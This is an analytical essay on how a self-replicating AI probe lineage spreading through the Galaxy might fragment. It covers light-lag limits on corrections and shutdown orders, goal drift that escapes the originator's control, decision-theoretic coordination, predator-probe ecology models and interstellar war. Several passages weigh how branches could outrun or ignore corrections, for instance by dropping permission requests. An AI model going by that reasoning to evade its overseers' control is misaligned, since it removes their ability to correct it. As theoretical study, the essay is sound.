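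Hanson's later work supports part of this argument. He finds that a branch can stay competitive while occasionally diverting a tiny share of its resources, far behind the frontier, to colonists who stay where they are. Selection works only weakly against such colonists. He also expects that a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require, so the first settlers could keep their star indefinitely. In that case, most of the territory would end up held by colonists with whatever goals the passing frontier branches had given them, and selection would have had little influence on those goals.

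But the race may destroy much of what the winner wants. If two branches each burn 90% of every star's usable material to gain speed, the one that wants computers has only 10% left to build them from. It can burn less as the unclaimed stars run out, because the last stars it settles have nowhere to send probes. Both branches might do better if they agreed to slow down, but each would need a reason to believe the other would keep the agreement.

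Waiting also means that selection does not test the goal during the race. A branch that plans to build computers later behaves the same as one that plans to carve statues. If an error replaces one plan with the other, the branch flies just as fast, so selection does not remove the error. The original goal can survive the race, but only the lineage's own checks protect it from such errors.

### Which goals would last at the frontier

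The goals best able to survive this competition are long-term ones that benefit from more territory and allow any means of getting it, such as making as many computers as possible or simply spreading. An AI that has chosen to fill the Galaxy probably has a goal of this kind already. If its probes also expand as fast as they can, a change would give a branch little advantage, and most changes that affect speed would slow it down.

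Other goals do badly at the frontier. An AI that wants to protect one star may launch enough probes to build a defensive zone and then stop. An AI that is content with a single working computer has even less reason to keep launching them. An impatient branch is also at a disadvantage, because it will use resources for immediate reward that a rival would use for launches.

Restrictions on how a branch may expand can slow it just as much. Suppose every colony must ask the original AI for permission before it launches. A colony 1,000 light-years from home would wait 2,000 years for an answer. If copying and flight together take 550 years, each hop at that distance would take 2,550 years, and a branch that stopped asking would spread more than four times as fast. The original AI could avoid this delay by giving permission in advance, but it could not then stop a launch it disliked. A rule against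 using planets with life on them would slow a branch less if such planets are rare, since the branch could skip them with little delay.

A slower branch of probes could lose the race for new stars and still survive. In the microbial colonies, slower strains kept the ground they already held, and slower probes could too if defence takes as few resources as Hanson expects. That would not hold if the changed probes fed on their relatives, as they do in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022). Slower branches might also settle what the first wave left unused. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first one's speed, would reach about half as much space. Probes with a goal that selection had removed from the frontier could therefore still control a large part of the territory behind it.

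## Whether probes light-years apart can act as one agent

Hanson assumes that nobody can stop the race for the frontier. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists that race among the problems a singleton could solve. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including who gets which territory.

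By the EA Forum's definition, a singleton only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent, so it doesn't need a ruler. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic, but also a population together with the values its members have all come to share. A moral code could also make a population a singleton if it required everyone to favour others who follow it. A probe lineage might act as one agent by obeying one centre, following one policy or sharing one goal, and light lag affects these very differently.

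### How long an order takes to catch the frontier

Imagine that the frontier leaves home at speed *v*, and that *T* years later the original AI finds a flaw in the program and sends out a correction at the speed of light, *c*. When *t* years have passed since launch, the frontier has travelled *vt* and the message *c*(*t* − *T*). The message catches up when the two distances are equal, which happens at *t* = *cT*/(*c* − *v*). Its journey therefore takes

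*t* − *T* = *vT*/(*c* − *v*)

years, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Speed of the frontier | Time the correction needs | If sent 1,000 years after launch | Growth in the frontier's distance from home meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91% of light speed | *T*/109 | 9 years | 1% |
| 10% | *T*/9 | 111 years | 11% |
| 50% | *T* | 1,000 years | 2 times |
| 90% | 9*T* | 9,000 years | 10 times |
| 99% | 99*T* | 99,000 years | 100 times |

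How long a correction takes to catch the frontier depends on the frontier's average speed, including stops. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), probes fly 100 light-years at 1% of light speed and then take 1,000 years to replicate, so the frontier moves at 10/11 of the probes' speed, which is the 0.91% of light speed in the table. Probes that fly 5 light-years at 10% of light speed and then take 500 years to replicate have the same average speed. Even if sent a million years after launch, a correction would catch either frontier in about 9,200 years.

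Orders can therefore still reach the probes of a slow lineage. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* assumes that a civilisation whose probes fly at around 1% of light speed keeps the authority to shut down each one. A shutdown order would arrive in time, but a probe whose program had changed might not obey it.

A fast lineage is much harder to correct. A probe that flies to the nearest large galaxy at 99% of light speed arrives only about 25,000 years later than light would. If the original AI takes longer than that to find a flaw, its correction will reach the probe after the probe has begun work. If the probe flew at half light speed, the AI would have 2.5 million years to find the flaw.

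Late corrections can still be useful behind the frontier. A correction that starts *T* years behind the frontier gains on it all the way, so it reaches every installation within *T* years of that installation's founding, whatever the frontier's speed. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the installation does before the correction arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, so a correction that arrived 1,000 years after settlement would be too late to save a planet.

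The delay is longer if the flaw appears at the frontier, because the original AI first has to hear about it. Suppose a frontier colony finds a flaw 1,000 years after launch. If the frontier moves at half light speed, the news reaches home in year 1,500 and the correction catches up with the frontier in year 3,000. If the frontier moves at 90% of light speed, the correction catches up in year 19,000. The colony could instead send out its own correction, which would reach its nearest neighbours in about five years.

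### When two regions change the program separately

An AI that wants quick corrections therefore has a reason to let any installation issue them, but two installations may then fix the same flaw in incompatible ways.

The 64-bit clock that runs out after 585,000 years could split the lineage without any copying error or change in goals. Suppose two regions 10,000 light-years apart notice the problem in the same year. One installs a longer counter, while the other keeps the old counter and restarts it on an agreed date. Each update includes a new reference number for the hash check and spreads at light speed, so the two updates meet halfway after 5,000 years. From then on, installations that have adopted one update reject the other because it doesn't match their reference number. The lineage then has two programs with a border between them.

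Two regions are more likely to issue updates without knowing of each other's if they are farther apart or issue updates more often. If they are 10,000 light-years apart, one region's update can't take account of anything the other did in the previous 10,000 years, and takes another 10,000 to arrive. If each region issues an update every 10,000 years on average, at random times, the chance that the other issues one within that 20,000-year window is 86%. For neighbouring stars 5 light-years apart, the window is ten years and the chance is 0.1%. At one update per million years, the chance would be only 2% even for regions 10,000 light-years apart. Many overlapping updates would also be compatible.

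Forethought suggests that colonies could carry predetermined, perfectly preserved procedures for settling any differences between them. For example, if two regions adopted conflicting updates, every installation could use the one with the smaller reference number. This rule is arbitrary but gives the same result everywhere, so both regions would run the same program again within 10,000 years of the later update.

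Such a rule can't undo what a region did while following the losing update. It would also have to be a rule that updates can't change, because otherwise a region could make its own version win by including a new rule in its update. Allowing only one centre to issue updates would avoid conflicts but cause the long delays in the table, and the lineage would need a fixed order of succession in case that centre stopped transmitting.

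Cosmic expansion eventually makes reconciliation impossible between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together. After contact ends, probes in two such galaxies can adopt incompatible updates and never learn of each other's. A colony midway between them may receive both updates for a while and apply the rule for reconciling them, but the probes in each galaxy still know only their own. Relaying the messages doesn't help, because a relayed message can't travel faster than a direct light signal, which would never arrive. The original AI can foresee the loss of contact and use its last messages to set rules for afterwards, but it can't then correct a mistake in those rules.

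Forethought treats a loss of contact like this as a form of lock-in. If many independent groups send colonisation waves in different directions, it may become permanently impossible for all of them to coordinate, even if they later want to.

### Agreement without messages

Installations that share a policy can act together without orders. If two copies face the same problem with the same information, they should reach the same answer. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) compares this to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39, without either influencing the other.

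Probes that reach the same answer can, however, duplicate each other's work. Nicholson and Forgan point out that probes with the same algorithm and no communication may land at the same star and then follow the same path for the rest of their exploration. They would then waste most of their launches on duplicate visits.

Hofstadter considers a similar puzzle in which twenty people may each claim a prize, but nobody gets it unless exactly one person claims it. If all twenty reason alike, the best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim the prize only if one particular number comes up. Exactly one person then claims it about 38% of the time. Twenty installations within reach of the same free star could use this method to decide whether to send a probe, but about 36% of the time none would send one, and about 26% of the time two or more would.

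Installations can divide up stars better by comparing identifiers than by choosing at random. *Far coordination*, a forum post that its author calls early and rough, suggests that each node's identifier should begin with its parent's. The lineage could then assign each free star to the nearest installation and settle ties in favor of the one whose identifier comes first. An installation that knows which others are in range can apply this rule without contacting them. Its knowledge will be a few years out of date, so some installations at the frontier would still claim the same star.

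A rule like this is enough if the installations want the same outcome. If each could gain by breaking it, they need another reason to cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who decide in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

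An agent who considers only what her action causes will defect, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each ends up with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory, in which she treats her decision as the output of a function that she and her twin both compute, and asks which output would have the best result. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and both get $1 million. Hofstadter had earlier proposed a similar idea called superrationality. Superrational thinkers know that they all reason alike, and know that the others know it, so each picks the option that would be best if everyone picked it.

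### Objections to relying on likeness

Many intelligent people reject this reasoning. Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each person made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One defector said that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. The friends were not copies of one another, so the result doesn't show what copies would do. But two copies of an AI that reasoned like the defectors would both defect, even if they were identical.

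An AI that follows causal decision theory, which counts only an action's causal effects, could solve the problem of cooperation between its probes before the first launch. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the theory advises an agent to stop using it in future dilemmas if it can. While there is only one copy, the original AI can write cooperation into its program, and the change will cause all its descendants to cooperate. Once the copies have separated, none can change another's program by changing its own. Whether probes cooperate may therefore depend more on whether their maker thought about the problem before launch than on which decision theory is correct.

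Functional decision theory also relies on a kind of reasoning that nobody has satisfactorily explained. To compare options, an agent has to imagine what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output, much as one might imagine 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap and call it the theory's main drawback, but they argue that mathematicians reason well enough about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality. In a purely physical model, one twin's policy has no effect on the other's, so choosing a policy instead of a single action doesn't by itself produce cooperation.

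In practice, the copies may no longer be exact, so their decisions may match only some of the time. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an agent whose decisions are 80% correlated with another's expects an 80% chance that the other will cooperate if it does. Hofstadter's payoffs for a single pair are $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator if only one defects. If the chance of a match is 80% whichever option the agent chooses, cooperating is worth $2.40 on average and defecting $1.80. Cooperating is worth more whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. With the million-dollar payoffs, a chance slightly above half is enough.

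Upgrades would gradually use up this margin. If each upgrade to either installation has a 1% chance of making its decisions unrelated to the other's, so that they match only half the time, cooperation with Hofstadter's payoffs stops being worthwhile after 85 upgrades. With the million-dollar payoffs, it stays worthwhile for nearly 700. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows why copies should settle the disputes where defecting is most tempting while the copies are still very alike.

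Some agreements fail if even one member breaks them. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that one other person might waver begins to waver too, then realises that everyone else is probably thinking the same. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and says that cleverer players may fall into it sooner.

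In this game, holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all the others will too. With twenty players, each of the others has to be about 89% reliable. With 10¹¹ installations, each could have at most about a 1 in 43 billion chance of failing. A lineage might manage that for copies with working hash checks, but not for installations that had learned and redesigned themselves independently. It would be safer for the lineage to avoid plans, such as staying hidden from the rest of the Galaxy, that a single installation could ruin.

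### What copies can know about one another

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and someone who predicts her accurately to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer if they work and receive the same sum. Probes at different stars receive different inputs, so one that sees an unfamiliar ship may start building defences while its copy 1,000 light-years away keeps mining.

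This doesn't break a common policy if the policy already covers both cases. In the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose a policy that assigns an action to every possible observation. The mining probe then knows what its copy would do if it saw a ship, but for 1,000 years it doesn't know whether the copy has seen one. Copies can therefore coordinate well on plans that depend on old shared information, such as the star map they carried at launch, but poorly on plans that depend on recent local events.

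*Far coordination* proposes a way to extend this. Before a colony ship leaves, colony and parent exchange copies of their decision-makers. Later, each side can run its copies of the other's decision-makers and ask what they would choose in a given situation. The method works at any distance because a computation gives the same result wherever it runs. However, the copies represent the other side as it was at departure, so if the real decision-makers have since changed or lost power, each side learns only what the other would once have wanted.

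The post offers two ways to deal with such changes. The decision-makers could freeze their values and methods of deciding, though a frozen lineage would adapt poorly to surprises. Alternatively, the two sides could exchange new copies by radio from time to time, which is practical between stars but much harder between distant galaxies. As a compromise, all the colonies could keep a frozen constitution and allow other changes within it, with regular updates inside each galaxy or cluster.

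### Goals that refer to their holder

Much of this machinery is needed only when installations pursue different outcomes, and even exact copies may do so from the start. Philosophers call a goal such as "as much computing as possible, anywhere" agent-neutral because it ranks outcomes the same way whoever holds it. A goal that refers to its holder, such as "my survival" or "my resources", is agent-relative.

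In a hypothetical example, two identical probes reach an asteroid belt with 100 units of usable metal. Each can either share the metal by taking only half, or grab it by mining in a rush and guarding what it takes. Each probe that grabs wastes 20 units. The numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem.

| What the probes do | Metal for probe A | Metal for probe B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
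| Both share | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A grabs, B shares | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A shares, B grabs | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Both grab | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If the probes' goal is to turn as much metal as possible into computers, whoever owns them, only the total matters. Sharing raises the total by 20 whatever the other probe does, so both share. They don't care whether the shares are equal. If A's factory made 10% more computers from each unit of metal, B would let A have the whole belt and might offer itself as raw material. The probes could still disagree about whose factory was better, but at this distance they could compare measurements within hours.

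If each probe wants as much metal as possible for itself, grabbing gains it 20 more units than sharing, whatever the other does. The probes are rivals from the day they arrive, and their hash checks preserve the rivalry. They could still share for the reasons given by Hofstadter and by Yudkowsky and Soares, since each gets 50 units if both share and only 30 if both grab. With these payoffs, sharing is worthwhile only if they are more than 75% likely to choose alike. Their agreement depends on this similarity, whereas probes with the neutral goal would share even with a stranger that wanted the same thing.

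The bargain is harder to keep if one probe arrives first. Suppose the first probe can take everything, again wasting 20 units, so that it gets 80 and its copy gets nothing. Before launch, when neither knows which will be first, each would average 40 units under a policy of grabbing and 50 under a policy of sharing. But once a probe knows it is first, it would gain 30 units by grabbing instead of sharing.

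Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar temptation in the case of a traveller dying in a desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. If she reasons that paying will gain her nothing once she is safe, the driver sees that she won't pay and leaves her behind. A functional decision theorist pays, because being the sort of agent who pays gets her the lift. By the same reasoning, the probe that arrived first would share. A causal reasoner would share only if its program had committed it to sharing before it learned the result.

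Even a neutral goal gives an installation reasons to survive and gather resources, but only as means to that goal. The installation will give up both if another installation could use the resources better.

An AI that cared about its own survival would have a reason not to copy itself exactly. If it were a realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues describe one, it would judge each possible probe by the AI's present goal. A probe that protected the original AI would score better than one that protected itself, so before launch the AI would replace "my survival" in the probes' goal with a description of the original. All the probes would then share one goal. But an AI that fled in a hurry might just copy its files and send out rivals, each protecting itself.

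A goal that names the original AI as the one to serve causes difficulties later. The original will have rebuilt itself many times, and if it ever left two successors, the probes might disagree about which to serve. Even if they agreed, a colony beyond the cosmological horizon could do nothing more for the original. The colony's program would still contain the goal, but none of its actions could advance it, so the colony would act on whatever lesser aims it had.

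### Whether distance alone divides an agent

Big Think argues that distance is enough to break up a society, because the things that make it a single structured whole become impossible. If a trader sends an offer 500 light-years away, a remote descendant receives the reply 1,000 years later. After a few rounds of bargaining, the delivery ship needs at least another 1,000 years for the round trip.

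The argument is strong for people, who die long before the reply arrives, but weaker for an AI that can wait 1,000 years and still want what it wanted when it made the offer. Some of the difficulty would remain, because the metal on offer may be gone by the time the buyer accepts. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that in ancient Israel, authority moved only as fast as the runners who carried laws, warnings and political instructions. So places can share common rules even when messages between them are slow. But a runner's journey took a small part of a ruler's life, whereas a message across the Galaxy takes 200 rebuild cycles.

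Contrary to Big Think, Forethought holds that colonies too far apart to communicate could all remain true to the original, provided that each expedition has stable values. The argument depends mostly on that condition, because colonies that far apart could not notice or repair differences produced by learning or redesign.

By Bostrom's definition, many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A branch that changed its goals beyond the horizon would therefore leave the rest of the lineage as secure as before. A branch that did so inside the Local Group would remain within reach of the others indefinitely, and the lineage would stop being a singleton unless the others could bring that branch back under control.

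## Whether war between sub-lineages would loosen their hold on territory

An attempt to bring a changed branch back under control could lead to war. If the branches destroyed each other, or stopped spreading in order to fight, some stars might be left free. That depends on who moves into a star system after its owner loses it.

Astronomers have modelled a crude form of this war, in which some probes turn into predators that consume others of their lineage for raw material. They wanted to know whether predation could explain why nobody has seen an alien probe, so they examined how many probes of any kind would survive. Their results also show which probes would hold the territory.

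### Predators that cannot catch their prey

In a review of astrobiology, Chyba and Hand (2005) asked why self-replicating probes would not evolve to prey on one another. They expected a food chain to form and slow the probes' spread through the Galaxy, though they did not claim it would stop the spread. They also doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers for a model of such an ecology.

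Forgan (2019) points out in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that cannibalising another probe is probably the most energy-efficient way to make a copy. Probes would have more reason to do this as other material ran out. Ellery describes an argument that unrestrained probes would turn the Galaxy into about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations and then cannibalise one another.

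If probes check their programs, a copying error is unlikely to create a predator, because the error would have to produce a working predator and also get past the check. A branch whose goals had changed through learning or redesign could deliberately start preying on other probes, and the models would apply to it equally well.

Wiley replied that predators reduce their prey only if they can catch them. Animals stop to rest and feed, and they don't spend their lives fleeing a central point, whereas probes fly outward at top speed. One probe can hardly intercept another between stars at a tenth of light speed. A predator's best chance comes when its prey stops to copy itself, but the predator has to stop and copy itself too. Predators that copied themselves less often could catch up in one direction, but the other probes would keep spreading in all the rest.

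This argument gives better reason to expect the expansion to continue than to expect the original probes to survive. Suppose a predator appears on the frontier at distance *r*₀ from home, and its descendants spread at the frontier's speed, *v*. The originals reach a star at distance *d* from home after *d*/*v* years. The predators reach it after (*r*₀ + *s*)/*v* years, where *s* is the star's distance from the place where the first predator appeared. Since *s* can't be greater than *d* + *r*₀, the predators arrive at most 2*r*₀/*v* years after the originals. If the frontier moves at 1% of light speed and the predator appears 1,000 light-years out, the originals have each star to themselves for at most 200,000 years.

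Wiley concedes that if predator probes always killed and their prey had no defences, the predators would eventually wipe out the original probes in a finite galaxy. Fleeing helps only while there are new stars to reach, and probes would fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of a billion years.

He also concedes that some stars might never be visited. If predators spread back through settled space but not outward, the stars beyond them lie in what he calls a predator shadow. Predators that appeared on enough sides of home could enclose the originals. Wiley thinks good engineering would make so many mutations very unlikely. The idea also requires a predator that can't settle an empty star, although it descends from machines built to do so.

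### Forgan's network of 500 stars

Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. He scattered 500 stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre and joined them in a branching network along which probes could travel. If *R* is the number of original probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, then

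d*R*/d*t* = *b*ᵣ*R*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *d*ᵣ*RP* − *O*ᵣ + *I*ᵣ

d*P*/d*t* = *b*ₚ*RP* − *d*ₚ*P* − *O*ₚ + *I*ₚ.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change, per million years.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| *b*ᵣ*R*(1 − *R*/*K*) | Originals copying themselves, each at rate *b*ᵣ when material is plentiful; growth stops when their number reaches *K*, the most the star can support |
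| *d*ᵣ*RP* | Originals lost to predators, in proportion to how often the two types meet |
| *b*ₚ*RP* | New predators built from the originals they consume |
| *d*ₚ*P* | Predators that break down or starve |
| *O*ᵣ and *O*ₚ | Originals and predators that leave for neighbouring stars |
| *I*ᵣ and *I*ₚ | Originals and predators that arrive from neighbouring stars |

The flow of probes from one star to another is proportional to the number of probes at the first star and to their speed, and inversely proportional to the distance between the stars.

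The equations tend to produce cycles. When originals are common, predators multiply and eat them. The predators then run short of food and die off, which lets the originals recover. At a single star with no limit on the number of originals, Forgan found a cycle of 8.6 million years. Ellery gives the period as 2π times the square root of the product of the two types' characteristic times, which comes to 8.1 million years with Forgan's rates. Ellery likewise concludes that predation leads to cycles rather than extinction.

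When Forgan limited the originals to 20,000 per star, the cycles died away and both populations became steady. Setting each rate of change to zero, with *b*ᵣ = 0.6, *d*ᵣ = 1.333, *b*ₚ = *d*ₚ = 1 and *K* = 20, gives 1,000 originals and about 430 predators at each star. Predation leaves each star with 93% fewer probes than it could support, but still occupied.

Forgan then ran the full network with probes starting at only one star. When probes moved between stars at a moderate rate, the populations soon settled. When the rate was a million times lower, each star's early history depended on which probes happened to arrive from its neighbours, and the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final totals were much the same. When he let copying rates vary from star to star, the total kept oscillating, but large numbers of originals still survived. He concluded that predation is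 at best a weak explanation for the absence of alien probes.

At Forgan's copying rate, a population with plenty of material takes 1.2 million years to double, whereas Freitas's design copies itself in 500 years, so Forgan's timescales should not be taken as predictions. The survival of the originals also depends on the rates he chose. If predators were 1,000 times as good at turning originals into new predators, the steady population would be one original per star. In the equations, which allow fractions of a probe, a population can recover from such low numbers, but a real one might die out. The predators at that star would then starve, leaving the star empty until more probes arrived.

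### Predators that can also mine

Forgan's predators starve because they can eat nothing except other probes. Foxes without rabbits are in a similar position, but a predator probe descends from a machine that builds copies of itself from asteroids. Chen and colleagues argued that a mutation would be unlikely to make it give up ordinary raw material. With *R* and *P* again standing for originals and predators, their equations for the whole population are

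d*R*/d*t* = α*R* − β*RP* − *BR*

d*P*/d*t* = δ*RP* − γ*P* + *AP* + *BR*.

Here α is the rate at which originals copy themselves, β the rate at which predators consume them, δ the rate at which predators grow by doing so, and γ the rate at which predators fail. Forgan's model has the same four terms, but Chen and colleagues put no upper limit on the population. *B* is the rate at which originals mutate into predators, so *BR* is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. *A* is the rate at which predators copy themselves from ordinary raw material. Chen and colleagues assume that α is greater than *B* and that *A* is greater than γ, so predators can mine and build faster than they break down.

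The term *AP* reverses the result. The table shows the growth rate per predator for the values in one of the paper's examples (δ = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and *A* = 0.95). It leaves out new mutations, and the units of number and time are arbitrary.

| Originals present | Growth rate if predators eat only probes (δ*R* − γ) | Growth rate if they also mine (δ*R* − γ + *A*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
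| 1 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.75 |

Predators that eat only probes decline when there are fewer than two originals, which gives the originals time to recover, but predators that can mine keep multiplying even when no originals are left. In the same example, the originals grow at a rate of 0.99 − 0.5*P*, which is negative whenever there are more than 1.98 predators. The number of predators rises above that level and stays there, so the originals die out.

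The predators then multiply at a rate of 0.75, compared with 1 for originals in a lineage that never mutates. Chen and colleagues consider these rates comparable, so the mutants fill the Galaxy about as well as the originals would have. The outcome is the same if *B* is zero and the mutation happens only once. Chen and colleagues expect new predators to keep replacing the old ones.

The result depends mainly on whether *A* is greater than γ. If predators fail faster than they can mine and build, the originals survive. In an extreme example with no mining and γ = 5,000, the populations settle at about 47,600 originals and two predators.

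A designer could therefore try to make changed probes fail, for instance by including a code that shuts a probe down when it no longer recognises the original type as its own kind. Chen and colleagues advise against this because, if the code links feeding to recognition, a single mutation might affect both and produce predators that eat only originals. The total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. Their advice suits a builder who wants as many probes as possible, of any kind. An AI that wants its own goal to survive should prefer predators that starve, even if that means fewer probes overall.

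### What changes hands

When predators can live on ordinary rock, as their ancestors did, predation changes which probes hold a star system but doesn't leave it empty. The lineage could therefore lose its original goal everywhere and still hold the whole Galaxy. The evidence is two toy models, since nobody has data on how probes would fight. But the main step, that a probe able to take over a star system can probably also live there, is simple enough to trust without exact numbers.

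The probes in both models do not think. They meet at random, and fixed rates determine what follows. Chen and colleagues define the prey as whichever type loses from these encounters, so they assume who wins the war and calculate the consequences. A real installation could see predators coming and build defences, or agree on a border with them. Predators with foresight might leave some originals alive to harvest later, or trade with them. Chen and colleagues mention only briefly that builders might program probes to evade, fight or cooperate with rivals.

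Most of these strategies would leave a star under some sub-lineage's control. But an installation that plans ahead might also wreck a star system so that its enemy can't use it. The predators in the equations never do this, because they destroy other probes only to build more of themselves.

### Whether a star system is easier to defend or to attack

Forethought's study of lock-in argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could hold off every opponent inside its territory. It could build enough loyal AIs to watch everyone else, and keep copies of everything important in so many places that only worldwide destruction could stop it. A divided lineage lacks that dominance, because each branch has its own loyal AIs and perhaps equally good weapons.

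The lineage's situation is closer to the study's exception for alien civilisations, which might be at least as powerful as the institution. If nobody can threaten occupied territory, each side keeps its territory, which can stay locked in. If invasion or destruction is feasible, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it hard to say what would happen.

Distance favours the defender. An invader has to bring its equipment across light-years and slow down on arrival, while the defender can draw on a whole star system's energy and material. This is broadly why Hanson expects a settled colony to need far fewer resources than its invaders. The defender may also see the attack coming. If it notices a probe's launch from *D* light-years away, it has *D*(1/*v* − 1) years before the probe arrives, where *v* is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed.

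| Speed of the attack | Warning from 5 light-years away | Warning from 1,000 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 45 years | 9,000 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| 99% | 18 days | 10 years |

An attacker that only wants to destroy its target doesn't need to slow down. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130,000 megatons of explosive, and a launcher that can send probes to other galaxies could presumably send one. Small installations could dodge it, unlike a planet, because accelerating at even a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity would move them 1.2 million kilometres in 18 days. The projectile's speed also makes it vulnerable, because each gram of dust that the defender scatters in its path would strike it with the energy of a 130-kiloton bomb. A branch that concentrates its industry on one planet is therefore easy to destroy,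 and would be much safer spreading it among thousands of asteroids.

An attacker may be able to avoid physical combat by hacking its rival. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could destroy a dominant institution, mainly because of cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage where power is centralised. It is less worried about computer viruses that arise by accident, because error correction removes most of the variation that evolution needs. But branches of one lineage would know each other's programs unusually well. If one found a flaw in the code they had inherited, it could send an attack by radio at the speed of light, and every installation that still had the flaw would be exposed. A branch could protect itself by redesigning its software after the split, but its decisions might then match its relatives' less closely, which would weaken any cooperation that depends on their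 deciding alike.

A large branch can also combine the resources of many stars to attack one. If an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win, a branch with 10,000 stars could take any single star it chose, but it might use up the output of 100 stars to gain one. A branch that wanted resources would lose more than it gained from every conquest, though one that mainly wanted its rival gone might still attack.

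Fear of punishment could deter some attacks. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that punishment would fail between galaxies, because neighbours might need millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and because they would prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave punishing the aggressor to others. The essay concludes that justice has to be local and proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe. News of an attack takes only about five years to travel between neighbouring stars, so punishment is more practical there, although each neighbour might still leave it to the others.

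According to the same essay, each star or galaxy would govern itself without much fear of conquest if defence were much easier than attack. Early claims would then matter a great deal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that could force hard-to-reverse decisions on humanity. Such a grab is hard to reverse if the first owner can defend what it has taken, so the borders in a divided lineage at the time of the split might last indefinitely.

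If attack is much easier than defense, one branch will probably defeat the rest and take over their stars. Territory becomes empty only if each side can destroy the other's installations and neither can protect new ones.

### How much a war would have to destroy

Even a very destructive war might not empty the Galaxy for long, because any surviving installation can copy itself again. If war destroyed 99.9999% of 10¹¹ installations at random, 100,000 would survive. If these were scattered evenly through a disk 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, more than nine in ten of the emptied stars would lie within 450 light-years of a survivor. A frontier moving at 0.91% of light speed, as in the slow expansions described earlier, would cover that distance in about 50,000 years. The war would have to destroy every installation, or continue against the survivors, to keep the Galaxy empty.

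A lasting standoff could leave smaller gaps. If each branch can destroy anything within 50 light-years of its border, neither can hold the strip between them. Two branches that divide the Galaxy along a straight line through its centre would leave an empty strip 100 light-years wide, which is about 0.13% of the disk. If the lineage has instead split into hostile squares 1,000 light-years on a side, the strips cover 19% of the disk. With squares 200 light-years on a side, they cover 75%. The 50-light-year range is invented, but the comparison shows that war opens large gaps only when the lineage has divided into small pieces whose borders nobody can defend.

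The branches would have reason to avoid such a standoff. Each loses the use of the stars in the strip, so both would benefit from an agreement to share them if they could trust each other to keep it. Forethought's predetermined procedures for settling differences might not help, because they are meant for colonies that kept the same values, and a branch at war may have abandoned both the values and the procedures.

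### Branches that stop expanding

A branch might also leave stars free by losing interest in them. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, modelled this with percolation theory, the mathematics of whether a porous material has a connected path for fluid to flow through. He assumed that ships have a limited range, so each colony can reach only a few neighbouring stars. He also assumed that each colony soon develops its own culture, because messages between stars take so long. With probability *P*, the colony develops a colonising culture and settles the stars within reach; otherwise, it never settles another star.

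The outcome depends on whether *P* is above a critical value, *P*c. Below it, expansion always stops, because every colonising colony is eventually enclosed by colonies that don't expand. Above it, expansion can continue without limit but leaves small unsettled voids, each surrounded by colonies that don't expand. When *P* is close to *P*c, both the settled and the empty regions can be any size.

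Expansion dies out if each colonising colony founds, on average, fewer than one other colonising colony. If every star has *N* neighbours, a new colony has at most *N* − 1 unsettled ones, because its parent occupies one, so it founds at most *P*(*N* − 1) colonising colonies on average. With *N* = 6, this rough calculation gives a minimum *P* of one fifth. The true threshold is higher because several colonies often compete for the same star. Simulations put it at about 0.31 for a cubic grid, in which each point has six neighbours. Wiley reports that Landis used a grid of this kind with *P* = 1/3, barely above the threshold, although he thought five neighbours more realistic.

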